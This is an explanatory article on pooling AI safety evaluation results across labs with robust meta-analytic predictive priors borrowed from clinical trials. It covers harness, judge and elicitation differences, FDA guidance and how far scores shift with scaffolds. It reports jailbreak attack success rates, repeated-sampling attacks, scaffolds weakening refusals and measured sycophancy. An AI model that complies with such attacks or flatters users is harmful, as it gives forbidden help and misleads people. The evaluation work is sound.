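# Robust Meta-Analytic Predictive Priors for Pooling AI Safety Evaluation Results Across Labs

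## The pooling problem and the statistical ideas it needs

A robust meta-analytic predictive (MAP) prior is a statistical tool from clinical trials. It combines the results of earlier studies into a starting estimate for a new one, and gives those results less weight when the new data contradict them. Medical statisticians developed it so that they could run trials with fewer patients on placebo. People who test AI models for unsafe behavior have a similar problem. Several organizations often test the same model and get different numbers, and someone then has to decide what those numbers imply for a setting that none of them tested.

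In an invented example, three labs have each tested the same language model on requests it should refuse. Lab A reports 6 violations in 200 test items, Lab B 24 in 300 and Lab C 40 in 200. The violation rate, the share of test items on which the model does the unsafe thing, is therefore 3% at Lab A, 8% at Lab B and 20% at Lab C. A fourth team plans to deploy the model with its own instructions and tools. It wants to know the rate in that setting and can afford 40 test items. Small tests are common when each item is a long task. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that a single task in some benchmarks can easily cost hundreds of dollars in model usage. The 40 items alone will give a rough estimate. Adding the 700 items from the other labs could make that estimate more precise, but it could also make it misleading.

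### Why the labs disagree

Every lab tests a model inside a harness, the code and settings that give the model test items and score its answers. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a harness determines what context the model sees, how it calls tools, when it retries a failed step and when it stops, yet published scores usually carry only the model's name. These choices can change results greatly. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), one automated attack succeeded on 2% of requests against a base model and on 38–60% across the harnesses tested. The target harness is the harness in which the fourth team wants to know how the model behaves.

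Labs also differ in their judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as a violation). In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025), in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons". On a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden content), two Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic judge, which tended to misclassify tactful redirections as compliance.

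Labs also differ in elicitation, the effort testers spend on getting a model to show a behavior or reach its full ability. A lab that tries each harmful request three times and counts any success will generally report a higher rate than a lab that tries once.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions people draw from them, for reasons like these. Pooling requires more than comparison does, because it merges the numbers into one estimate. A usable method has to treat disagreement between labs as part of the data.

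### Priors, posteriors and counts

A prior is a probability distribution for an unknown quantity before new data arrive, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose an analyst thinks the violation rate is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, then sees ten items without a violation. That outcome has probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 if the rate is 5%, and 0.80¹⁰ = 0.11 if it is 20%. The posterior probability of the lower rate is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.11), or about 0.85.

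Real analyses allow every rate between 0 and 1, and the beta distribution is a convenient prior for such rates. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and carries the information of *a* violations and *b* safe answers. If a test then yields *y* violations in *n* items, the posterior is Beta(a + y, b + n − y). For example, an analyst who starts from Beta(1, 9), with mean 10%, and finds 2 violations in 40 items ends at Beta(3, 47), with mean 6%. The prior in this example has the same weight as 10 test items, which is called its effective sample size.

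Evaluators of AI models already use this arithmetic, mostly with priors that carry almost no information. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) applies it separately to each prompt in a jailbreak benchmark. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) recommend a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, partly because the usual large-sample formulas can break down on small tests. With 0 violations in 40 items, the textbook standard error is zero, so the confidence interval is a single point. The Beta(1, 1) prior instead gives a Beta(1, 41) posterior, which leaves a 5% chance that the true rate exceeds 7%.

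Analysts usually describe how rates vary between labs using log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. Going from a rate of 1% to 2% raises the log odds by 0.70, from −4.60 to −3.89, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only 0.04. This scale suits violation rates because they are often near zero, where an increase of one percentage point can double the risk. Log odds can also take any value, so a normal distribution on that scale never implies a negative rate. The three labs have log odds of −3.48, −2.44 and −1.39, which are almost evenly spaced, although in percentage points the gap between B and C is more than twice the gap between A and B.

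### Three ways to use the other labs

Suppose now that the fourth team runs its 40 items and finds 2 violations.

Under full pooling, the team treats all 740 items as one test and finds 72 violations, a rate of 9.7% with a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 12%. The interval is narrow because the calculation assumes that every harness has the same true rate. The labs' results are inconsistent with that assumption, since A's 3% and C's 20% both fall far outside the interval.

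No pooling means using the 40 items alone. The observed rate is 5%, and with a uniform prior the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 16.5%. With an interval this wide, the team could not tell whether the model misbehaves once in sixty requests or once in six.

Partial pooling assumes that each harness has its own true rate and that these rates scatter around a common center. The analyst estimates the scatter from the data, usually as the between-source standard deviation, tau, where a source is one set of results from one lab under one harness. Tau measures how much true rates differ between sources on the log-odds scale, apart from sampling error. When tau is near zero, partial pooling approaches full pooling, and when tau is very large, the other labs' results have little effect on the estimate. The amount of data also matters. In the reliability model of *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability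 Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), estimates for groups of test questions with few observations are pulled toward the other groups' results, while estimates for groups with many observations stay close to their own.

When labs disagree as much as A, B and C, partial pooling gives something like the Beta(1, 9) prior used above. The estimate is then 6%, with an interval of about 1% to 14%. The gain over testing alone is modest, as it should be, because 700 items from three harnesses that disagree provide little information about a fourth.

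All of this assumes that the sources are exchangeable. Their true rates may differ, but before seeing results the analyst must have no reason to expect any source's rate to be higher or lower than the others.

### Where the method comes from

Clinical statisticians faced the problem in the control arm, the group of patients who receive placebo or standard treatment. Earlier trials had often given the same control treatment to hundreds of people, and ignoring their data seemed wasteful. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* credits a 1976 paper by the statistician Stuart Pocock with five questions, including which historical data are relevant and how many additional patients they are worth. Pocock treated each historical rate as a biased version of the current one. In the notation of *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*,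 θₕ = θ + δₕ, where θ is the current rate, θₕ the historical rate and δₕ the bias. The bias is random, with mean zero and a variance that determines how much less historical patients count than current ones. The review *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* points out that the analyst had to fix this variance in advance.

Beat Neuenschwander and three colleagues addressed this gap in *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (2010). They fitted a random-effects meta-analysis, a partial-pooling model for whole studies, to the historical trials. The model estimates how much control rates vary between trials and then predicts the rate in a new one, and this prediction is the MAP prior. In one case, 930 historical patients from 11 fairly similar trials provided about as much information as 90 new patients. In another, 363 patients from four more varied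 trials provided about as much as 20. However much historical data is available, the equivalent number of new patients cannot exceed the ratio of within-trial to between-trial variance. For the three labs, one item at a 10% rate has a variance of about 11 on the log-odds scale, and the labs' log odds have a variance of about 1.1, so the limit is around 10 items, even if each lab tests a million more.

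*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a completed trial that used the method to test the drug secukinumab in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. In eight earlier trials, 127 of 513 placebo patients had responded, with rates from 12% to 37%. The trial's statisticians used a Beta(11, 32) prior, equivalent to data from 43 patients, so the trial needed only six new placebo patients. One of the six responded, which moved the estimated placebo response rate to 12/49, or 24%. Of the 24 patients on the drug, 15 responded, and the trial met its criterion for success.

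Suppose instead that 30 of the 40 new controls had responded. Beta(11, 32) would have become Beta(41, 42), with a mean of 49%, far from both the historical 26% and the new 75%. This is called prior-data conflict, and a single beta prior always produces a compromise between the two. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) addressed the problem in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* by mixing the MAP prior with a second, weakly informative distribution, which dominates when the new data fit the history badly. The analyst sets the second distribution's weight in advance, as the probability that the history is irrelevant. Weber and colleagues observe that MAP priors often have heavy tails and lose influence under conflicting data even without this component, but adding it makes them lose influence sooner.

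Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, list the robust MAP prior as one of six priors that borrow more from old data when it agrees with the new data. They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration has recently recommended Bayesian methods for analyzing trials.

### From trials to evaluations

The clinical terms have fairly direct counterparts in AI testing.

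| Clinical trial | AI safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Historical trial | Source |
| Control arm of the new trial | Small test under the target harness |
| Control treatment, the same in every trial | The model, in the same version for every source |
| Patient population and surrounding care | Harness |
| One patient | One test item |
| Response | Violation |
| Assessor of outcomes | Judge |
| Variation between trials | Between-source standard deviation (tau) |

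Pocock also set six conditions for using historical controls, which Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) reprint in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*. Most apply easily to AI evaluations. The treatment must be precisely defined, which here means a single model version, and the methods of evaluation must be identical, which includes the judge. Another condition requires that the same organization ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators. Taken literally, this rules out pooling across labs. But Hatswell and colleagues report that historical data only occasionally meet the conditions exactly, and they replace the pass-or-fail list with questions about how the studies differ. A MAP prior also allows for differences between studies, and it gives the historical data less weight when their results vary more.

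The comparison is weaker in three places. First, labs may test the same model on the same items, whereas two trials enroll different patients, so their sampling errors are independent. If the items in a shared public benchmark happen to be unusually easy to refuse, every lab that uses it will report a low rate. Their agreement then looks like independent confirmation, the estimate of tau comes out too small, and the prior is more certain than it should be. Repetition within one source causes a similar problem. OpenAI ran its jailbreak benchmark with 60 questions in roughly 20 variations each, so its prompts, about 1,200 in total, are far from independent.

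Historical trials are over before the new trial begins, whereas labs may publish in the same week as the target test or after it. This doesn't change the result of a given analysis, since Weber and colleagues note that building a prior first and updating it later gives exactly the same posterior as analyzing everything together. However, an analyst who already knows the target result can choose sources that agree with it. Writing the prior down in full before seeing the current data guards against this, and Chen and colleagues describe the ability to do so as one of the MAP prior's attractions for regulators.

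The most serious difference is that labs choose their harness on purpose. Trials differ in local practice and in the patients who happen to enroll, and it is often reasonable to model those differences as a bias that averages zero. A red team builds its harness to provoke failures. Human testers working for OpenAI wrote one of its test sets by probing OpenAI's own models until they failed, and the company then replayed the same conversations to Claude models. OpenAI said it therefore expected Claude to do well on them. When an analyst can predict the direction of a difference before seeing any data, the sources are not exchangeable, and a larger tau is a poor remedy because it widens the prior without moving its center. Labs also choose what to publish. *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* notes that, in trials, a borrowing method cannot recover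 studies that never reached the analysis.

### What exists so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an application of robust MAP priors to safety results from several labs. This use borrows a method from another field and still has to be assessed.

Several of the ingredients are in use separately. Luettgau and colleagues offer software for partial pooling across test items, subject areas and models, which is probably the closest existing work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, pooled partially across its five tasks. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that models that pool this way "remain largely absent from AI evaluation practice". Hariri and colleagues propose using an older model's results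 as the prior for a newer version, but they test the idea only on simulated models, and their algorithm gives each old result the same weight as a new one. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) uses a robust mixture, but for an ordinary regression whose prior comes from a language model, not for a test of the model's safety.

Researchers have mostly combined safety results from different sources in words. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) computes no pooled effect across incompatible outcomes and does not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence when the judge or the number of attempts is unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines how strong a conclusion a single source can support. It leaves combining sources to safety cases, the structured arguments developers make for deploying a system.

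## Deciding what to estimate and which results to admit

The fourth team wants to know how often the model will misbehave in its product, but that question is ambiguous. "How often" could mean per request or per determined attacker, and "misbehave" could cover anything from a rude reply to working malware. The team should therefore start by writing down the estimand, the exact quantity that the analysis should estimate. It should do this before reading anyone's results, or it will be tempted to pick a question that fits the available numbers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also puts objectives first, then the runs, then the analysis.

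### The five parts of the estimand

| Part | The fourth team's choice | May a source differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated release it will deploy, with the developer's usual safeguards on | No |
| Item population | Harmful requests that its customers could plausibly send | Somewhat, if the topics and difficulty are similar |
| Target harness | Its own instructions, tools and sampling settings | Yes, within limits; tau measures this variation |
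| Judge criterion | The answer gives help that the company's written policy forbids | The criterion, no; the judge who applies it, yes |
| Number of attempts | One per request | Only if the analyst can convert the result |

In words, the estimand is the probability that this release, running inside the product, gives forbidden help on one attempt at a harmful request of the kind customers might send. Chouldechova and colleagues write such a quantity as

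α = P[s(L(P; φ); P) = 1], where P follows the distribution D.

P is a request, D is the population of requests, and L(P; φ) is the model's answer under the settings φ. The function s equals 1 when an expert applying the written policy would decide that the answer meets the criterion. A test records only a judge's verdict, which can be wrong, so a lab's reported violation rate is an estimate of α that may be biased.

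The number of attempts should depend on the risk. If an attacker can freely resend a request fifty times, the relevant rate is the share of requests that succeed at least once in fifty tries. An earlier study reported that Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of the same prompts at a high temperature (a setting that makes answers more random) and found at least one success for 83% of the prompts. They used a different judge, which may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the 49 extra tries.

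### When two rates measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires the estimands behind the rates to be comparable, and measurement validity requires each rate to measure its estimand.

They explain coherence with a medical example. Suppose researchers compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The new treatment will tend to look better even if it does nothing, because fewer people die in two years than in three. Enrolling more patients doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of a meaningless difference more precise. A medical journal would reject this comparison, but they found an equivalent one in well-cited work on jailbreaks. One paper reported 89% success for its own method, which varies the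 model's sampling settings, and 31% for a rival that appends an optimized string of characters to the request. It drew 392 answers per request for its own method and had a scoring model choose the most promising one, but drew only one answer per request for the rival. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a violation, the chance that 392 answers include at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

In their replication of the first method, sampling settings made little difference to the success rate for a single answer, which stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The rate for at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. Two labs that used different temperatures might therefore have comparable results on one estimand and very different results on the other. An analyst has to fix the number of attempts before deciding which harness differences matter.

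Validity can fail because of the items or because of the judge. The 160 prompts mentioned above included requests for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any policy forbids answering. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten prompts about political activities and found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A source that used such items would show a high violation rate for a model that was behaving well.

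In a hypothetical case from the paper, two systems both truly violate on half of all requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected reported rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly misses on the second. When several labs test the same model, the judge's mistakes can differ in this way between harnesses. For example, the paper suggests that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may draw more garbled answers, which common judges are known to count as successful attacks.

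Pooling also needs both conditions, but the first in a weaker form. Strictly, the model's rates under two different harnesses are two different estimands, so requiring identical estimands would leave nothing to pool. Partial pooling allows this difference as long as the sources are exchangeable. Unequal numbers of attempts break that assumption, so if Lab C had allowed three attempts per request and the other labs had allowed one, Lab C's 20% would have to be converted before it was pooled.

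### The benchmark's questions or all such questions

"The violation rate" is still ambiguous, because it could mean the rate on the test items or the rate in the wider population they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) makes the same distinction for correct answers, calling the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

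Suppose a model always violates on 10 items of a 100-item benchmark and never on the other 90. Every rerun gives 10%, so the rate on this benchmark is known exactly, but the rate on all similar requests is still uncertain because another 100 items might have included 6 that trigger violations, or 15. The estimate of that wider rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points, and rerunning the same items a thousand times would not reduce it. If instead the model has a 10% chance of violating on every item, one run again gives a standard error of 3 points, but ten runs per item reduce it to about 1 point, both for this benchmark and for all similar requests.

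Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, describes two sets of reasoning questions on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. On questions about whether arguments were logically valid, they were less consistent on each question but varied less from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the second result more. The summary also notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider population.

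Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a difficulty for each question. These usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. The partial-pooling models used for MAP priors belong to the same family.

The fourth team's customers won't send benchmark items, so it wants the generalized rate. It should check which of the two rates a lab's confidence interval is meant for, because an interval that reflects only the variation between reruns is too narrow for the generalized rate. Even the wider interval assumes that the items resemble a random sample of the population. Items in safety test sets often don't, because their writers tend to keep the prompts that produced something interesting, and no standard error accounts for that selection.

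### How often, or how far at best

Violation rates measure propensity, which is how often a model does something under given conditions. Many safety tests instead measure capability, which is what the model can do at its best, such as whether it can break into a computer network.

Propensity and capability evaluations call for different amounts of elicitation. For propensity, elicitation should match the target setting, and a lab that pushes harder will report a rate that is too high for that setting. For capability, a lab should push as hard as it can, and any shortfall makes the result too low. Suppose three labs report success rates of 5%, 10% and 60% on the same hacking tasks. If these are propensity results, the rate in a new setting may well lie somewhere in the middle. If they are capability results and the 60% is valid, the model can do at least that well, and the two lower rates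 are mostly due to weaker elicitation. A MAP prior would average the three, so capability results need the separate treatment described later.

Some red-team findings answer neither question. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves as an existence proof, where testers look for one example of a bad behavior rather than measure how often it occurs. Such a finding can be very important, but it has no denominator, so it can't enter a meta-analysis. The team should report it next to the pooled rate.

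### Pocock's conditions, adapted

With the estimand settled, the team can decide which results to admit. Pocock's six conditions are still a good starting point.

| Pocock's condition for historical controls | Version for AI evaluations |
|---|---|
| They received a precisely defined treatment, the same one as the new controls | The lab tested the target's exact model version, with the same safeguards |
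| They took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | The lab used a similar rule for what counts as a test item, and the developer hasn't changed the system since |
| The earlier study evaluated treatment in the same way | The lab used the same written criterion, and someone can check its judge's error rates |
| Their important characteristics had a similar distribution | The mix of topics, languages and difficulty is similar |
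| The same organization ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators | The documentation is good enough for the target team to rerun the test |
| Nothing else suggests that their results should differ | Nobody can predict from the harness whether the rate will be higher or lower |

The condition about the organization needs the most adapting. Investigators who work together share habits that aren't written in the protocol, such as how they handle a patient who misses a visit. Test engineers have similar habits, such as how they handle a run that crashes. Documentation can only partly substitute for a shared organization, and tau has to account for the variation that remains.

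The last condition probably excludes the most sources. It rules out items that testers chose because this model or a competitor had failed on them, and any harness with much heavier elicitation than the product will face, unless the team can estimate the effect and adjust for it.

### What the FDA asks of borrowed data

The closest thing to official rules for choosing sources is FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026), a non-binding draft guidance for drug companies. It still appears to be a draft, since the paper *Standardized Dynamic Borrowing* (October 2026) cites it as "not for implementation" and the review *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (November 2026) also lists it as a draft.

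FDA first asks companies to justify borrowing, including whether they could manage without it. AI evaluators should take this question seriously too. By the previous section's calculation, results as scattered as those of Labs A, B and C can never be worth more than about 10 target items. If an item costs a few cents, the fourth team should run more items instead of borrowing. If an item costs several hundred dollars, borrowing saves a few thousand dollars at best, minus the cost of the team's time spent on the search. Borrowing makes more sense when the sources agree better than these do, or when the team can't run more items at any price.

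A company that borrows should identify and review all the relevant evidence, and set its standards for inclusion before searching. For AI evaluations, the search would cover developers' system cards, government institutes, papers, leaderboards and shared repositories, with its date recorded. The agency wants companies to consider each source's quality, design and relevance. Relevance includes how similar the estimands are, whether the studies measured outcomes differently, how recent the data are and what has changed since they were collected.

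The review must also include evidence that the drug doesn't work, and the company must describe how it avoided preferring favorable studies. In its plan, the company describes every source it used, and every source it excluded and why. For a developer that wants to release a model, the favorable sources are those with low violation rates. Without Lab C, the other two labs have 30 violations in 500 items, or 6%. With Lab C, the total is 70 in 700, or 10%. Lab C's 20% violation rate is not a good reason to exclude it, though there may be other reasons. Similarly, a critic of the developer would need a reason other than Lab A's violation rate to exclude Lab A.

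FDA suggests that choosing the borrowing method while blind to the results of the earlier trials can help. AI results are usually public and often well known, so full blinding is rarely possible. A workable substitute is to give a colleague a description of each harness with the scores removed and ask whether to admit its results.

The team can use the same exercise to test exchangeability by asking a few colleagues to rank the harnesses by expected violation rate. If the rankings agree, the sources are not exchangeable as they stand.

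When a source's estimand doesn't match the new trial's, the FDA suggests reanalyzing the old data with the method planned for the new trial. This requires data on individual patients, which the agency prefers anyway. It warns that reanalyzing completed studies can introduce bias, because the analyst may fit the method to results that were high by chance. An evaluator who has a lab's stored answers can likewise rescore them with the target judge, and should choose that judge before looking at the new scores.

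*Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports objections to parts of the draft. Two industry groups said that the documentation could discourage companies from using Bayesian methods, and a policy institute at Duke University said that companies can't always hand over raw data. The American Academy of Pediatrics asked the agency to clarify that old data have no rigid age limit and that what matters is whether they still apply. This is sensible for AI as well, because a two-year-old result may be usable if it comes from an open model that hasn't changed, and a two-week-old result is useless if the developer has since replaced the model.

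### A record sheet for each source

To apply any of these rules, the team needs the same facts about every source. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for evaluation results, made up of five blocks. The team can also use this format as a record sheet.

The first block covers who produced the result: the model's developer, an independent party or the person who submitted the record. It also records whether the result came directly from a test run or was copied from a paper or leaderboard. The second identifies the model and how the testers ran it, either through a company's online service or with particular software on their own machines. The same model can give different outputs under different providers or software versions. The third records generation settings such as temperature and the number of samples. The fourth describes the score,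 including its range and whether lower is better, since a score of 0.31 that is good for toxicity would be poor for working code. The fifth is optional and holds the individual prompts, answers and scores.

For a safety result, the sheet should also state the violation criterion, the judge and its instructions, the number of attempts, which safeguards were on, and how the testers chose their items.

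Most published results would leave much of this sheet empty. By May 2026 the paper's repository held more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. With each format weighted equally, 27% of records include the platform that ran the model and 23% include the temperature. Across individual results, the platform is missing or marked unknown in 98% of cases. Only 30% of records, again with formats weighted equally, include the number of samples behind the score. Without that number, readers can't distinguish 3% of 30 items from 3% of 3,000.

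Batzner and colleagues record a missing setting as missing rather than filling in a default. An analyst should do the same, then ask the lab or check its code for the value. If the model version, the criterion or the number of attempts is still unknown, the estimand is unknown too, and the team has to exclude the source. If only the temperature or the token limit is unknown, the team can usually admit the source as another harness with its own peculiarities, flag it, and repeat the analysis without it.

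When a lab doesn't report how many items it ran, we can sometimes work out the number from its confidence interval. If a lab reports a rate of 8% with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3 points, the textbook formula implies about 0.08 × 0.92/(0.03/1.96)², or roughly 310 items. This works only if the lab used that formula and ran each item once.

Individual answers are the most valuable part of the record because they reveal problems that no setting would. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the results answer by answer with the official ones. On one benchmark, the official answers from one model, Pythia, were all empty and scored zero, while the local run produced real answers and slightly higher scores. In a safety test, a judge might well count empty answers as refusals, so a broken connection could make a model look very safe.

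### Sources that are not independent

Besides test items, labs may share judges and sometimes entire results, and the team has to check for each.

Republished results are the simplest case. A leaderboard copies a developer's figure, a paper copies the leaderboard, and a search finds all three. If Lab A's result entered the analysis twice, the average of the log odds would correspond to a rate of about 6% instead of 8%. Signs of a duplicate are rates that match to the last decimal, equal numbers of items and a record copied from a document. The team should keep the record closest to the original run. Batzner and colleagues give every run its own identifier and let the analyst remove duplicates, partly because records that look like duplicates may be real disagreements. Their repository holds two valid scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from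 different harnesses.

Shared items are harder to see, and the benchmark's name is not a reliable guide. In the rerun, a change in the data software reordered the rows of one benchmark, so it had no test examples in common with the official version even though both followed the same recipe. The team should compare the text of the items. If the labs did share items, it can also check whether the model failed on the same ones. Suppose two labs each found violations on 10 of the same 100 items. If the failures were unrelated, about one item would appear on both lists. An overlap of eight would mean the second lab had found mostly the same failures as the first.

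Ignoring this can cause large errors. If three labs run all 100 items on the model that always fails the same 10, an analyst who counts 300 independent results will calculate a standard error of 1.7 points for the wider population of requests, when the correct figure is still 3. The labs' results will also be identical, so the estimate of tau will be close to zero. An analyst who has the individual answers can model the difficulty of each item, as Keller and colleagues do. Otherwise, a cautious choice is to use one lab's results for the group and check how much the estimate changes when another lab's results replace them.

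A shared judge produces agreement in a similar way. Suppose the true violation rate is 1% in every harness, and all the labs use a judge that catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of safe answers. Each lab would then expect to report 0.90 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or about 6%. The labs would seem to confirm one another's results, but about 85% of the reported violations would be false alarms. Adding more labs with the same judge would not reveal the problem, but having a person read a few dozen flagged answers probably would.

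Several results from one lab also need care, because harnesses built by the same engineers are likely to share instructions, code and assumptions about what counts as a violation. Three such results therefore provide less information about how another organization's harness will behave than three results from different labs would.

### When to refuse

The team should leave a source out if any of these is true:

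- The model version, the violation criterion, the number of items or the number of attempts is unknown, or differs from the target in a way that the team can't convert.
- The result reuses data that the analysis already contains.
- The harness or the choice of items pushes the rate in a known direction by an unknown amount.

The team should decide whether to admit a result from the description of the test, write down the reason, and apply the same standard to low and high rates. If only one source remains, the data cannot show how much rates differ between harnesses, so any prior would depend on a guess about tau. In that case, the team should normally report the results from its own 40 items alone.

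## How far scores move when only the harness changes

Even well-chosen sources will disagree, so the fourth team needs to know how large the between-source standard deviation, tau, usually is. Its own three sources are too few to estimate tau precisely. The log odds for Labs A, B and C have a standard deviation of 1.05, but the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 0.5 to 6.6, even if we ignore sampling error. The team therefore needs evidence from other cases in which people tested one model in several ways.

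To see what different values of tau mean, suppose that the model violates on 10% of requests in a typical harness.

| Tau | Range that covers 95% of harnesses |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% to 14% |
| 0.5 | 4% to 23% |
| 1.0 | 1.5% to 44% |

Results from other harnesses are very informative about the result on a new one when tau is 0.2, but barely informative when tau is 1.0.

We can put published comparisons on this scale by taking the standard deviation of their log odds. For two results, this is the gap between their log odds divided by √2. The standard deviation is the same whether a benchmark counts safe or unsafe answers, because switching only reverses the sign of the log odds.

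### Six models, four interfaces

The most detailed evidence from safety tests comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). A scaffold is the part of a harness that adds steps around the model, such as planning, tool use or a review of the answer. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), telling harmful requests from harmless ones (XSTest combined with OR-Bench), and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The models answered the same items through a direct interface and three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored runs in total. Gringras registered the hypotheses publicly before collecting the data.

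In the first scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviews the answer, and the model may revise it once. In the third, map-reduce, the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers each separately and merges the results. On average across models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers through the direct interface were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by only 0.8 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1).

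Individual models can differ widely from these averages. On the same sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered the share of Claude Opus 4.6's answers that resisted the user's opinion by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's share by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over all models on this benchmark moved by only 0.4 points, so an analyst can't correct a map-reduce result by adding back the average effect.

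The fourth team will deploy one model, so it should look at how much each model's results vary across the four interfaces. On sycophancy, the standard deviation of the log odds is 0.07 for Mistral Large 2, 0.09 for GPT-5.2, 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.35 for Opus 4.6 and 0.59 for Llama 4. Each result comes from about 500 items, so sampling error alone could explain the two smallest values.

The comparison closest to the fourth team's question uses XSTest's 125 unsafe requests. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of them through the direct interface and 83.2% under map-reduce. If every answer that wasn't a refusal counts as a violation, violations tripled from 7 to 21, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9. This is probably one of the larger changes, since Gringras cites it as an example of map-reduce weakening refusals.

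Part of the map-reduce effect reflects missing answer options more than the model's values. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and almost none of the sub-questions included the options. When Gringras restored them on 200 items, four of the five models tested regained between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 regained nothing.

### Question format and scoring

Gringras then gave five models multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The top model on sycophancy also changed, from GPT-5.2 with 57.1% on multiple choice to Opus 4.6 with 75.0% on open-ended questions. Opus 4.6 scored 42.1% on multiple choice.

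The gap on BBQ is the smallest of these in percentage points but the largest in log odds. Unsafe answers fell from 5.7% to 0.8%, a factor of seven. The lower figure represents only about five unsafe answers out of 600, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but a change that large would matter a great deal to someone estimating a violation rate.

A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. This makes them hard to interpret as facts about the models, but they are still useful for estimating tau, because two labs that used different formats would usually have scored the answers differently too.

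Changing only the scoring can also make a large difference. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords, and Gringras later replaced this classifier with a language-model judge. The two methods had a kappa of 0.35 on 11,622 answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. In one of them, it put the share of intermediate steps that leaked information at 39.3%, while the judge put it at 4.4%. Two language-model judges had a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of the answers. Labs that all use recent models as judges may therefore differ less than the keyword comparison suggests, although such judges can make the same mistakes.

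Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over all these benchmarks and scaffolds separates one model from another. The generalizability coefficient, which is the share of variation in such averages that reflects stable differences between models, was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The average could therefore be nearly useless or quite good for telling models apart. The interval is so wide partly because the calculation used only five models. The average was unstable mainly because models ranked differently on different benchmarks. In a separate analysis of individual answers, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. The scaffold figure is small partly because effects in opposite directions cancel out, so it doesn't imply a small tau for any particular model.

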